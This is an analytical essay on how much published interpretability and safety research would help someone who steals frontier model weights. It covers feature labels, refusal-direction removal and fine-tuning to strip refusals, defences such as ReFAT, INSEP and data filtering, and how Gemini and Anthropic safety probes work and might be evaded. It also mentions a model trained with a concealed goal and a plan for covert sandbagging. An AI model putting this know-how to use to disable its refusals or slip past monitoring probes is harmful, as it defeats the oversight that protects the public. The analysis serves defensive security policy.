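Someone who relies on published feature labels could choose the wrong feature to change. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined two features that both seemed to represent "green". When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red". Suppressing the other did not change it, because that feature mainly concerned the numerical codes for colours in software.

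They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick out the one in each group that affected the answer. A perfect ranking would score 0 and guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activate each feature. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, its score improved to 0.355, which is still poor. Anyone with a labelled graph would therefore have to test the features on the model to find out which ones matter.

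However, testing is getting cheaper. Lin and colleagues report that, given a good prompt, a frontier model can often build an interpretability tool for a few dollars. They also describe free software that lets a coding agent repeat published experiments on a different model.

### What each thief gains

The Dallas circuit is of almost no use to a thief, who can ask the model for the capital of Texas. The refusal circuit is more relevant, but it comes from a 2024 model and is only a rough guide to a model from a newer pretraining run. A thief who wants fewer refusals can fine-tune the stolen model without understanding the circuit.

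The method is more valuable, at least to a state laboratory. Without the papers, its researchers would have had to work out how to design the transcoder, correct its errors and prune the graphs. They would also have made mistakes the papers help them avoid, such as training on data in its original order, which gave significantly worse results. The papers might have saved a good team several months. But the method has been public since March 2025, and any laboratory able to use it on a frontier model has probably already tried it on open models. If Anthropic withdrew the papers now, the laboratory would lose very little.

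Such a laboratory might use circuits to improve the stolen model. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one he didn't write, apparently because recognising his name suppressed the features that would have led it to say it couldn't answer. Lindsey and colleagues also cite evidence that some errors in two-step questions occur because the second step comes too late in the network. They cite proposals to fix this by giving earlier layers access to later results. These are useful hints, but the laboratory would still have to turn them into better training and show that it worked. How much such understanding speeds up AI research in general is disputed.

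A state might also worry that the copy contains hidden behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a concealed goal. One feature connected with that goal was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 matching texts without the conversation format. Lindsey's team already knew the goal, but a thief would not. The method also misses a lot, so a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that the model was safe to use.

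A criminal group gains very little from published circuits. Fraud and extortion depend on the model's output, which the group can get by running the model. The free library is also hard to use on stolen frontier weights. It needs transcoders, which aren't publicly available for a closed model, and the 2025 version was designed for models that fit on a single chip, while Anthropic's are far too large for that. A capable coding agent could probably adapt the software, but the group would have little reason to do so.

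If the thief also has the developer's files, the gain depends on whether they include a replacement model for the stolen checkpoint. Anthropic has continued to analyse features in newer models, and Goel and colleagues used them in Claude Haiku 4.5, but it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has a full set of features for its strongest models. A matching set would save a state laboratory perhaps a few million dollars of computation and, more usefully, the months its staff would spend building and checking the tools. It would also remove the most difficult technical step for criminals, who could try to change the model's behaviour by adjusting labelled features. They would need a lot of trial and error, because the labels are a poor guide to what adjusting a feature does, and for most purposes fine-tuning would be easier.

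The saving will shrink if neuron-based tracing works as well on frontier models as it did on Llama, because a thief could then trace circuits with the weights alone. The main things left to steal would be the developer's labels and its records of which features had passed a test.

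## Refusal directions

Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on dozens of features, but a year before that study, another team had found a much simpler account of refusal in open models. The team also began by looking for a circuit but, according to its April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, it could trace only its rough outline and learned little from it, so it tried directions instead.

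A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Suppose the activations at some layer consist of two numbers, which average (5,2) on harmful requests and (1,2) on harmless ones. The difference between these averages is *r* = (4,0). The second number might track request length, which averages the same in both groups and so cancels out. The model will probably refuse a new request with activation (4.8,6), which lies far along *r*, and answer one with activation (1.3,6).

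The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does to the model's behaviour. The team added that the vector might represent harm or danger, or something nobody can interpret.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported the full results for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but mostly stopped refusing when the direction was suppressed. Strengthening the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three ways yoga benefits physical health, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. These changes in both directions are much better evidence that the direction controls refusal than a correlation would be.

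On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed complied with only 4.4% when its default instructions told it to avoid harmful content, but with 62.9% without those instructions. The higher figure is the relevant one for theft, because the thief decides what instructions a stolen copy gets.

### Is it really one direction?

Models decline requests for many reasons, but Arditi and colleagues mostly treated refusal as one behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. These included refusals on safety grounds, such as those for hate speech or help with crime, and refusals unrelated to danger, such as those for questions too vague to answer or requests that assume the model has a body.

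The 11 directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet strengthening almost any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests until they refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals varied by direction. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

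A feature dictionary helped explain this by showing that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and that each kind also had some of its own, which affected its style or subject. Suppressing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left 30–50% of the refusals that had other causes. So the 2024 account was too simple, but it was still roughly right for the refusals that matter to a thief.

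Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found little sign that a more complicated refusal mechanism is harder to disable. In the four models they tested, several features contributed to refusal, but suppressing one direction was still enough to make the models comply with many more harmful requests. They call such models "fail-open" because the model answers when one part of the mechanism fails.

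Some newer models are more resistant to having their refusals removed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Removing one candidate direction left the output coherent but reversed only 4% of refusals. Removing another eliminated 88% of refusals, but only because the model then produced nonsense. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports a test that removed much, but not all, of the refusal in an open model with 320 billion parameters.

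No one has published results for a closed frontier model. Most such models now reason before answering, so they may be more like GPT-OSS than like the chat models of 2024. If so, the published technique might barely work for a thief.

### What the technique adds to fine-tuning

The 2024 team discussed whether to publish a way to disable a safeguard. In its forum post, the team argued that the technique introduced no new risk, because others had already shown that cheap fine-tuning could undo safety training. It was slightly more cautious in the paper, where it acknowledged that the technique "marginally lowers the bar" for people who want an open model without refusals, but said that this did not substantially change the risks of releasing weights.

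The post's second reason doesn't carry over to theft. Every model in the study also had a public base version without safety training, so anyone who wanted a model that didn't refuse could start from that. A thief usually has only the finished checkpoint. For stolen weights, the argument therefore depends on fine-tuning alone, and it holds only if fine-tuning is about as cheap and easy as removing the refusal direction and does about as little damage to the model's abilities.

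Removing the direction from a model with 70 billion parameters takes under $5 of computing, according to Arditi and colleagues. Fine-tuning away the safeguards of a model that size would cost perhaps tens of dollars, a rough estimate based on figures in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The paper's fine-tuning runs on models of 6.9 billion parameters lasted up to 10,000 steps, and each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. *Deep Ignorance* also notes that several hundred steps or fewer have consistently been enough to undo existing safeguards. That many steps would take one or two chip-hours at 6.9 billion parameters and perhaps ten to twenty at 70 billion. Either technique would cost more on a frontier model, but still very little compared with the cluster the thief needs to run the model at all.

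The difference in skill is larger. Removing a direction requires no training run and no examples of harmful answers. Neel Nanda, who supervised the 2024 project, wrote in a later review of the forum post that he had wrongly assumed anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, came to be named after an adaptation of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. Nanda thinks it caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

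He still thinks that unlocked open models would have been available without the paper, since one capable person can make a version that everybody else downloads. The same would be true of a frontier model if its weights leaked. For a thief who keeps the copy private, saving skill matters less than it did for hobbyists, because running a model of several terabytes on a cluster is harder than a short fine-tuning run. The thief would also need to adapt software written for small open models.

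Removing the direction does little damage. Arditi and colleagues reported scores for the largest model in each of the five families. Scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on general knowledge and 1.5 on school mathematics. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because the test asks about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

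Careless fine-tuning can do much more damage. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, on 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. When they optimized only for this score, one model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%, so although it would answer anything, many of its answers would have been useless.

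Each of the 21 models still had a version that scored above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its accuracy. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size gave no protection. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model for some other purpose might therefore weaken its refusals without trying to.

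Developers could test their own models this way, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most frontier open models include no tampering tests. OpenAI, an exception, tried to produce the most dangerous version it could of its open GPT-OSS models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning cut the 120-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without reducing its abilities. Removing a refusal direction had hardly worked on the smaller model in that family. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that fine-tuning is the more dependable way to remove refusal from a recent model.

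The 2024 team was therefore mostly right about stolen weights but wrong about demand for unlocked open models. The technique saves a thief tens of dollars and some work on an older kind of chat model, and may save nothing on a newer one.

### Would it help to keep the direction secret?

A developer that studied refusal in its own model and kept the resulting vector secret would deny a thief very little. Joad and colleagues needed only 32 requests of each type to measure a direction, and anyone who can run the stolen model can compute the necessary averages.

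If the developer had published the vector for an earlier checkpoint, the thief would probably do better to measure it again, because Tsatsos found that further training rotates such directions somewhat. The developer's internal files would give the thief the right vector for the stolen checkpoint and might save an afternoon of work.

Records of how well different interventions worked would be more useful. If the developer had found that no single direction controlled refusal in its model, the thief would know to start with fine-tuning. The gain is modest, because the thief would learn the same thing from a few failed attempts.

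### Defences from the same research

Knowing how refusal fails has also helped researchers strengthen it. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied four quite different ways of writing jailbreak prompts. All four moved the model's activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal, so that the model represented a harmful request as harmless. When the researchers restored the refusal direction to its original strength, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

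They used this finding to design a defence called ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is suppressed, so the model has to learn other ways to recognise them. ReFAT made three models much more resistant to jailbreak prompts and took far less computation than earlier methods, which had to search for new jailbreaks during training.

Coalson and Hong extended the idea with training that runs in several rounds. Each round finds a refusal direction, suppresses it along with all those found earlier, and teaches the model to refuse without them. The finished models had several independent directions, any of which could cause a refusal. Six kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests.

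These are good results for a model on the developer's servers, where attackers can only send prompts. A thief can also change the weights, and the results against that are much worse. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including a ReFAT model and four others with defences, and successfully tampered with all five. A defence called TAR, designed to resist fine-tuning, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, it cut the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%, a loss few developers would accept in a product.

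Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to make the refusal direction itself harder to find. Their defence, from researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase, reduces a measure of how well the direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of the two groups along the direction, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances, which measure each group's spread. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, then *d* = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, *d* falls to 0.08. The groups overlap almost completely, so the difference between their averages contains very little information about what the model will refuse. Other parts of the training preserve the model's normal refusals and answers, so refusal has to depend on something else in the activations.

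The paper compared seven defences, including its own, on eight models of one to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks changed the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth used the prompt instead. The overall score combined resistance to attack with the quality of the model's answers, because a broken model also gives few harmful answers. For example, one defended model produced almost no harmful output but refused 86% of harmless requests.

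| Defence | Average score over the models tested | Models where it scored below no defence |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0 of 8 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 5 of 8 |
| None | 0.469 | – |

The next-best defence averaged 0.563. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older defences because it used their default settings. In a separate test on one model, adjusting the settings improved most of them, but none matched INSEP.

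Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and didn't test it, though it's the most important test for a stolen model. They also mention a defence from September 2026 that plants a strong decoy signal, so that an attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. A developer who used decoys would have good reason to keep them secret, but secrecy wouldn't stop an attacker from fine-tuning the model.

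### Willingness and knowledge

All of these defences are meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer usually remains in the weights, which is probably why so little further training can bring the answers back.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) separated willingness to answer from knowledge in two open models of about eight billion parameters. They used a standard set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that test knowledge related to weapons and hacking. They also asked each question eight or ten times without the answer options.

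The models often refused the open questions, Llama much more than Qwen. They almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and they were right about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on those they had answered. In Llama, where the result was clearest, activations for multiple-choice questions were only about a third as similar to the refusal direction as those for open questions. The direction affected whether the models would answer but had almost no effect on what they knew, since their multiple-choice answers stayed essentially the same when the researchers removed it.

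Choosing a letter is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, so the experiment provides little evidence of how useful the models would be to a criminal. But it does show why removing refusal can only release abilities that the model already has.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on more realistic tasks in a worst-case study. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own training tools. They removed GPT-OSS's refusals and also trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on computer security exercises.

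Biology scores rose a lot, mostly from removing refusal and using the browser. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts. The released model had never refused security tasks, so removing refusal could not help there, and extra training raised scores only slightly, within the margin of error. No version could complete the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints.

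The retrained model remained weaker overall than o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either area. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Those conclusions apply to a model from 2025. A current frontier model is far more capable, so removing its refusals would be much more dangerous. That added danger comes from the weights. A paper about refusal directions saves the thief the same small amount of work however capable the stolen model is.

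### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag documents. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, they used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

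The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the standard defences.

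Unlike a classifier on the developer's servers, this protection remains in a stolen copy. Interpretability research also gives the thief very little help against it. The missing knowledge isn't in the activations, so there is no direction to suppress.

Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI filtered GPT-OSS's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed refusal from GPT-OSS and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. The two then did about equally well in biology. Halving the data apparently made little difference, perhaps because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

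Filtering out hacking ability is also difficult. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-OSS mostly failed security exercises because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of tools and time, rather than a lack of specialist knowledge. A developer can't filter out general programming and planning skills without ruining the product. A biology filter would also remove some knowledge that vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let trusted users' models consult it. A thief could then steal that database too.

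The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this, but no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

A state laboratory would have scientific papers to give the model, and staff who understood them. A criminal group could give the model a search tool, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the group could then search for the material without the model, so the model would probably add little.

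## Probes: published designs and unpublished instances

Refusal training and data filtering change the weights, so their effects remain in a stolen copy, but probes stay with the developer. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes to screen requests to their commercial models, and in January 2026 each company's researchers published a detailed paper on how to build them. Neither paper included a working probe for the company's own model.

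A probe's design specifies which activations it uses, how it combines them and how to train it. An instance is the set of numbers produced by applying that design to one model, and it works properly only on that model and closely related ones. Any thief can read the published designs, but getting the instances requires taking the developer's files as well as the model weights.

### How a probe reaches a decision

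The simplest probe takes the weighted sum *w*·*h* and adds a constant *b* to get a score. A function called the sigmoid, σ, then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

The probe raises an alarm if *p* is above a threshold *τ*. Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers, and the probe has *w* = (2,−1), *b* = −1 and *τ* = 0.8. A token in a request for help with hacking has activation (2,1). Its weighted sum is 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, and adding *b* gives a score of 2, so *p* = 0.88 and the probe raises an alarm. A token in a recipe has activation (1,2), a weighted sum of 0 and a score of −1, so *p* = 0.27 and the probe raises no alarm.

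Training adjusts *w* and *b* on texts labelled harmful (*y* = 1) or harmless (*y* = 0) to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

*L* = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

For a harmful text, *p* = 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 and *p* = 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31, so the worst mistakes have the most influence. The developer chooses the threshold *τ* afterwards. A lower *τ* catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent customers.

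Probes are popular with developers because they take almost no compute to run. The model computes its activations anyway, and the probe only adds one weighted sum. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about eight billion.

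### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A probe that averages its weighted sums over the whole text can miss a short hacking passage in a long prompt, and a prompt to Google's Gemini can be about a million tokens long. In the example above, ten hacking tokens on their own average 3 and trigger the alarm. If 990 recipe tokens surround them, the average falls to 0.03 and *p* falls to about 0.27, the same as for a recipe.

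Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that this happens with real prompts too. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they placed attacks in very long inputs made up mostly of code, a probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks.

The design they selected divides the text into overlapping windows of ten tokens, averages each window and uses the highest average. In the example, the window that contains the ten hacking tokens averages 3, however long the recipe is. The probe also learns how much to weight each token in a window. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long inputs.

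| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weights over the whole text (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Running average, highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Selected design | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
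| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for million-token inputs don't fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the software has to keep moving them in and out.

The last column of the table covers short attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. The selected probe missed more than two in five of them. The running-average probe missed far fewer, but it also flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about computer security. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack, which rules out a probe with so many false alarms.

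The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. A probe paired with Flash could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, presumably by passing on fewer requests. Google used these findings when it put probes into its public Gemini service. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

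### Anthropic's probes and classifiers

Anthropic's researchers built a probe to detect harmful conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors both the request and the model's answer. It has to classify a conversation while the model is still writing, but the labels in its training data apply to whole conversations. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would make the probe more likely to flag those beginnings.

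Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score *z*ₜ at each position *t*, then weight the loss there in proportion to *e* raised to the power *z*ₜ. Suppose a harmful conversation has a smoothed score of −3 at a position near the start and 3 at one near the end. The later position gets 99.8% of the two positions' combined weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the start as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule gives the most weight to any confident false alarm.

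In the complete system, the probe screens all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cut-off of zero, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's and the conversation would continue.

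Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic also offered outsiders up to $35,000 to defeat the system. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions, but they found one serious weakness, defined as a single approach that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

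An older system without probes had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate is about a quarter of that, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single discovery. More important for theft, all the testers could send prompts and see the replies, but none had the weights. The result is therefore good evidence that the system holds up against ordinary attackers, but weak evidence about how it would fare against someone who has stolen the model.

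The basic arrangement was still in use in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and a separate classifier that helps decide what to block. On most of Anthropic's products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. One outside firm tested the cybersecurity safeguards for about 74 hours, using about 6,500 requests, and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic says getting past these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

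### What the papers contain

Both January papers are detailed enough for a competent team to build the same kind of probe on another model. They leave out everything specific to the companies' own models and customers.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Formulas for every design, the layer used, training settings, the size of each dataset, the rule for choosing a threshold | Formula, layers used, training loss and its settings, the weights for combining scores, the model behind the second classifier |
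| Kept | Trained probe weights, threshold values, attacks labelled by security experts, user traffic, the prompts that disguise attacks | Trained probe weights, production thresholds, training conversations, the fine-tuned second classifier, jailbreak attempts by outside testers |

Some of the unpublished material would be easy to replace. Google's main training set contained only 3,175 examples, of which 1,969 were attacks. A few security specialists could probably write a comparable set in several weeks.

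A thief might need far fewer examples to train a rough probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten examples of each. Adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary (negative) examples raised the probes' AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For spam, adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though adding too many made the probe worse. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer examples.

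Spam is an easy concept to detect, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that their success may not carry over to subtler ones. Telling an attack from legitimate security work is much harder, so Google had experts label harmless requests that look like attacks.

User traffic is the hardest of these items to replace. Showing that a probe wrongly flags only one request in 2,000 requires many real requests. At that rate, a probe would wrongly flag only about 17 of the 33,132 ordinary short prompts in Google's test set. Synthetic prompts are a poor substitute because false alarms tend to come from inputs nobody thought to include. The right threshold also depends on the traffic, so one service's threshold may not suit another.

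### What a thief could do with a design

Thieves who run their own copy of the model face no probes, so a paper about how probes work gives them nothing to remove or evade. Most thieves are in this position, because they steal the model to use it without the developer.

Some thieves would also want to control how other people use their copy. A state laboratory, for example, might offer the model to ministries and companies but block requests about weapons or politically sensitive subjects. The published probe designs would save it some development work. Google's researchers compared many designs and also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 more. A laboratory that copied the result could skip most of that work and avoid training on long inputs.

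The saving is still modest, perhaps a month or two for a good team, which would still have to collect its own examples and set its own thresholds. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, using public datasets in which the training and test examples were alike. The best designs had a typical AUC of about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a standard statistical method. A better design mainly helps with inputs that differ from the training data, such as very long ones.

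Whether this gain is harmful depends on what the thief blocks. When a state gives thousands of people access to a stolen model, blocking its use for making biological weapons keeps everyone safer. But the same design works just as well for political censorship. A criminal group that sells access to a stolen model has little reason to police its customers.

A thief who has the weights is better placed than an ordinary customer to defeat a probe that monitors the same network in the developer's live service. Most of this advantage comes from the weights, whether or not the thief has read a paper about probes.

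### The argument for secrecy

A developer might conclude from this that it should publish nothing about its probes. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. A thief would want to get past the developer's live probes.
2. The thief couldn't build something similar from the weights and general knowledge.
3. The developer can keep the information secret.
4. The protection is worth more than whatever secrecy costs.

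A thief may not care about the live service, because the stolen network is useful only to someone who can run it, and anyone who can run it already has the model without probes. A minority of thieves might still care. A state, for example, might have enough chips to study the copy but not to run a large operation with it, or it might want access to a newer and more capable model behind similar defences. It might also pass what it learned to people who have no copy.

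A secret design is also easy to reinvent. Kramár and colleagues had devised a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, started from an ordinary attention probe and independently produced much the same idea. If an automated search finds the design, a state laboratory's researchers probably would too.

A trained probe is harder to reproduce exactly than its design. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and the error rates varied considerably. A thief's own probe would presumably classify obvious cases the same way as the developer's and differ on borderline ones. Keeping the trained probe secret therefore has some value, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

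Probe designs and instances can both leak. Employees know the designs and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Instances are files that a developer can restrict to a few people and machines, but customers still learn something about a probe's behaviour every time the service refuses a request.

Keeping probe designs secret does much more harm than keeping trained instances secret. The running-average probe in Google's comparison was an earlier Anthropic design, and Google found that it flagged far too many harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's probe builds on another group's published work. If each company had kept its designs to itself, both would probably have worse probes. Outsiders lose very little when a developer withholds the trained weights of a probe for a closed model, because they can't compute the activations it needs.

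If a developer hides whether a safeguard is active, customers also can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary failure, or report a false alarm. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier language models by changing how the model worked instead of openly refusing. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Soon after the launch, it announced that it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

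### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers were arguing about this long before probes existed. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that an enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble", so its safety can't depend on keeping it secret. The same page quotes the computer scientist Steve Bellovin, who points out that Kerckhoffs was not telling anyone to publish everything.

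Modern ciphers meet this standard by keeping a random number, the key, secret, while the method can be public. In a comment on a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, Ed Felten gave one reason for keeping the key secret rather than the method: the odds that an enemy will guess a random key can be calculated. For a 128-bit key, the odds are one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 340 billion billion billion billion.

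*Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes a way to apply this idea to machine learning. Its defence includes a secret block that works like a key, and is designed to resist attackers who know the system's architecture and have the training data. The paper doesn't claim that the defence resists attackers who also have the secret block.

A probe's trained weights are a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. Google and Anthropic have published probe designs but not the trained weights, which would follow Kerckhoffs's principle exactly if the design were a cipher and the weights were its key. But the weights aren't random. They depend on the model's activations, which a thief knows, and on what counts as harmful, much of which a thief can guess. Nobody can calculate the odds of a thief getting close enough to the real weights. A probe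 retrained on the same model and similar data will also probably resemble its predecessor, whereas a new key has no relation to the old one.

Probes therefore fall short of Kerckhoffs's standard, and so do most other defences against jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past most defences in use when they knew how those defences worked. The CERIAS post argues that obscurity still works in many cases, but vendors shouldn't rely on it as their main protection. It recommends several layers of defence, so that a system can tolerate a flaw until somebody fixes it.

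The sensible policy for probes is close to what the two companies already do. Publishing designs gives a thief little and helps other developers a good deal. Keeping instances secret deprives the public of almost nothing and may slow an attacker down. It would be a mistake to rely on that delay, for example by reducing other defences because nobody outside the company has seen the probe.

### Restoring the live defences after a theft

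A developer can't add a probe to a stolen copy, but it can change the service that the thief might attack. It can retrain its probes, rely more on classifiers that the thief doesn't have, or replace the model.

Retraining the probe is the quickest response. A probe is tiny, and Google can train one on a single machine with a few of its chips, provided it has stored the activations. Most of the time would go into checking the result. Anthropic spent a month measuring its system on real traffic, and its outside testers put in more than 1,700 hours. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a weakness in the classifier, so a rushed replacement could leave the system less secure. The developer would have to change the training data, the layers the probe reads or its design, as well as the random starting values, to get a probe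 that differs much from the old one.

Separate classifiers are more promising because they don't depend on the stolen network. Anthropic's second-stage classifier uses Haiku 4.5, so someone who took only the weights of Sonnet 4.5 would not have it. It also makes different mistakes from the probe. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

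In normal operation, however, that classifier sees only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. After a theft, the developer would want it to see much more. Anthropic's paper gives an idea of the price, because it also tested a system that used two separate classifiers and no probe:

| System | Cost compared with the older system | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
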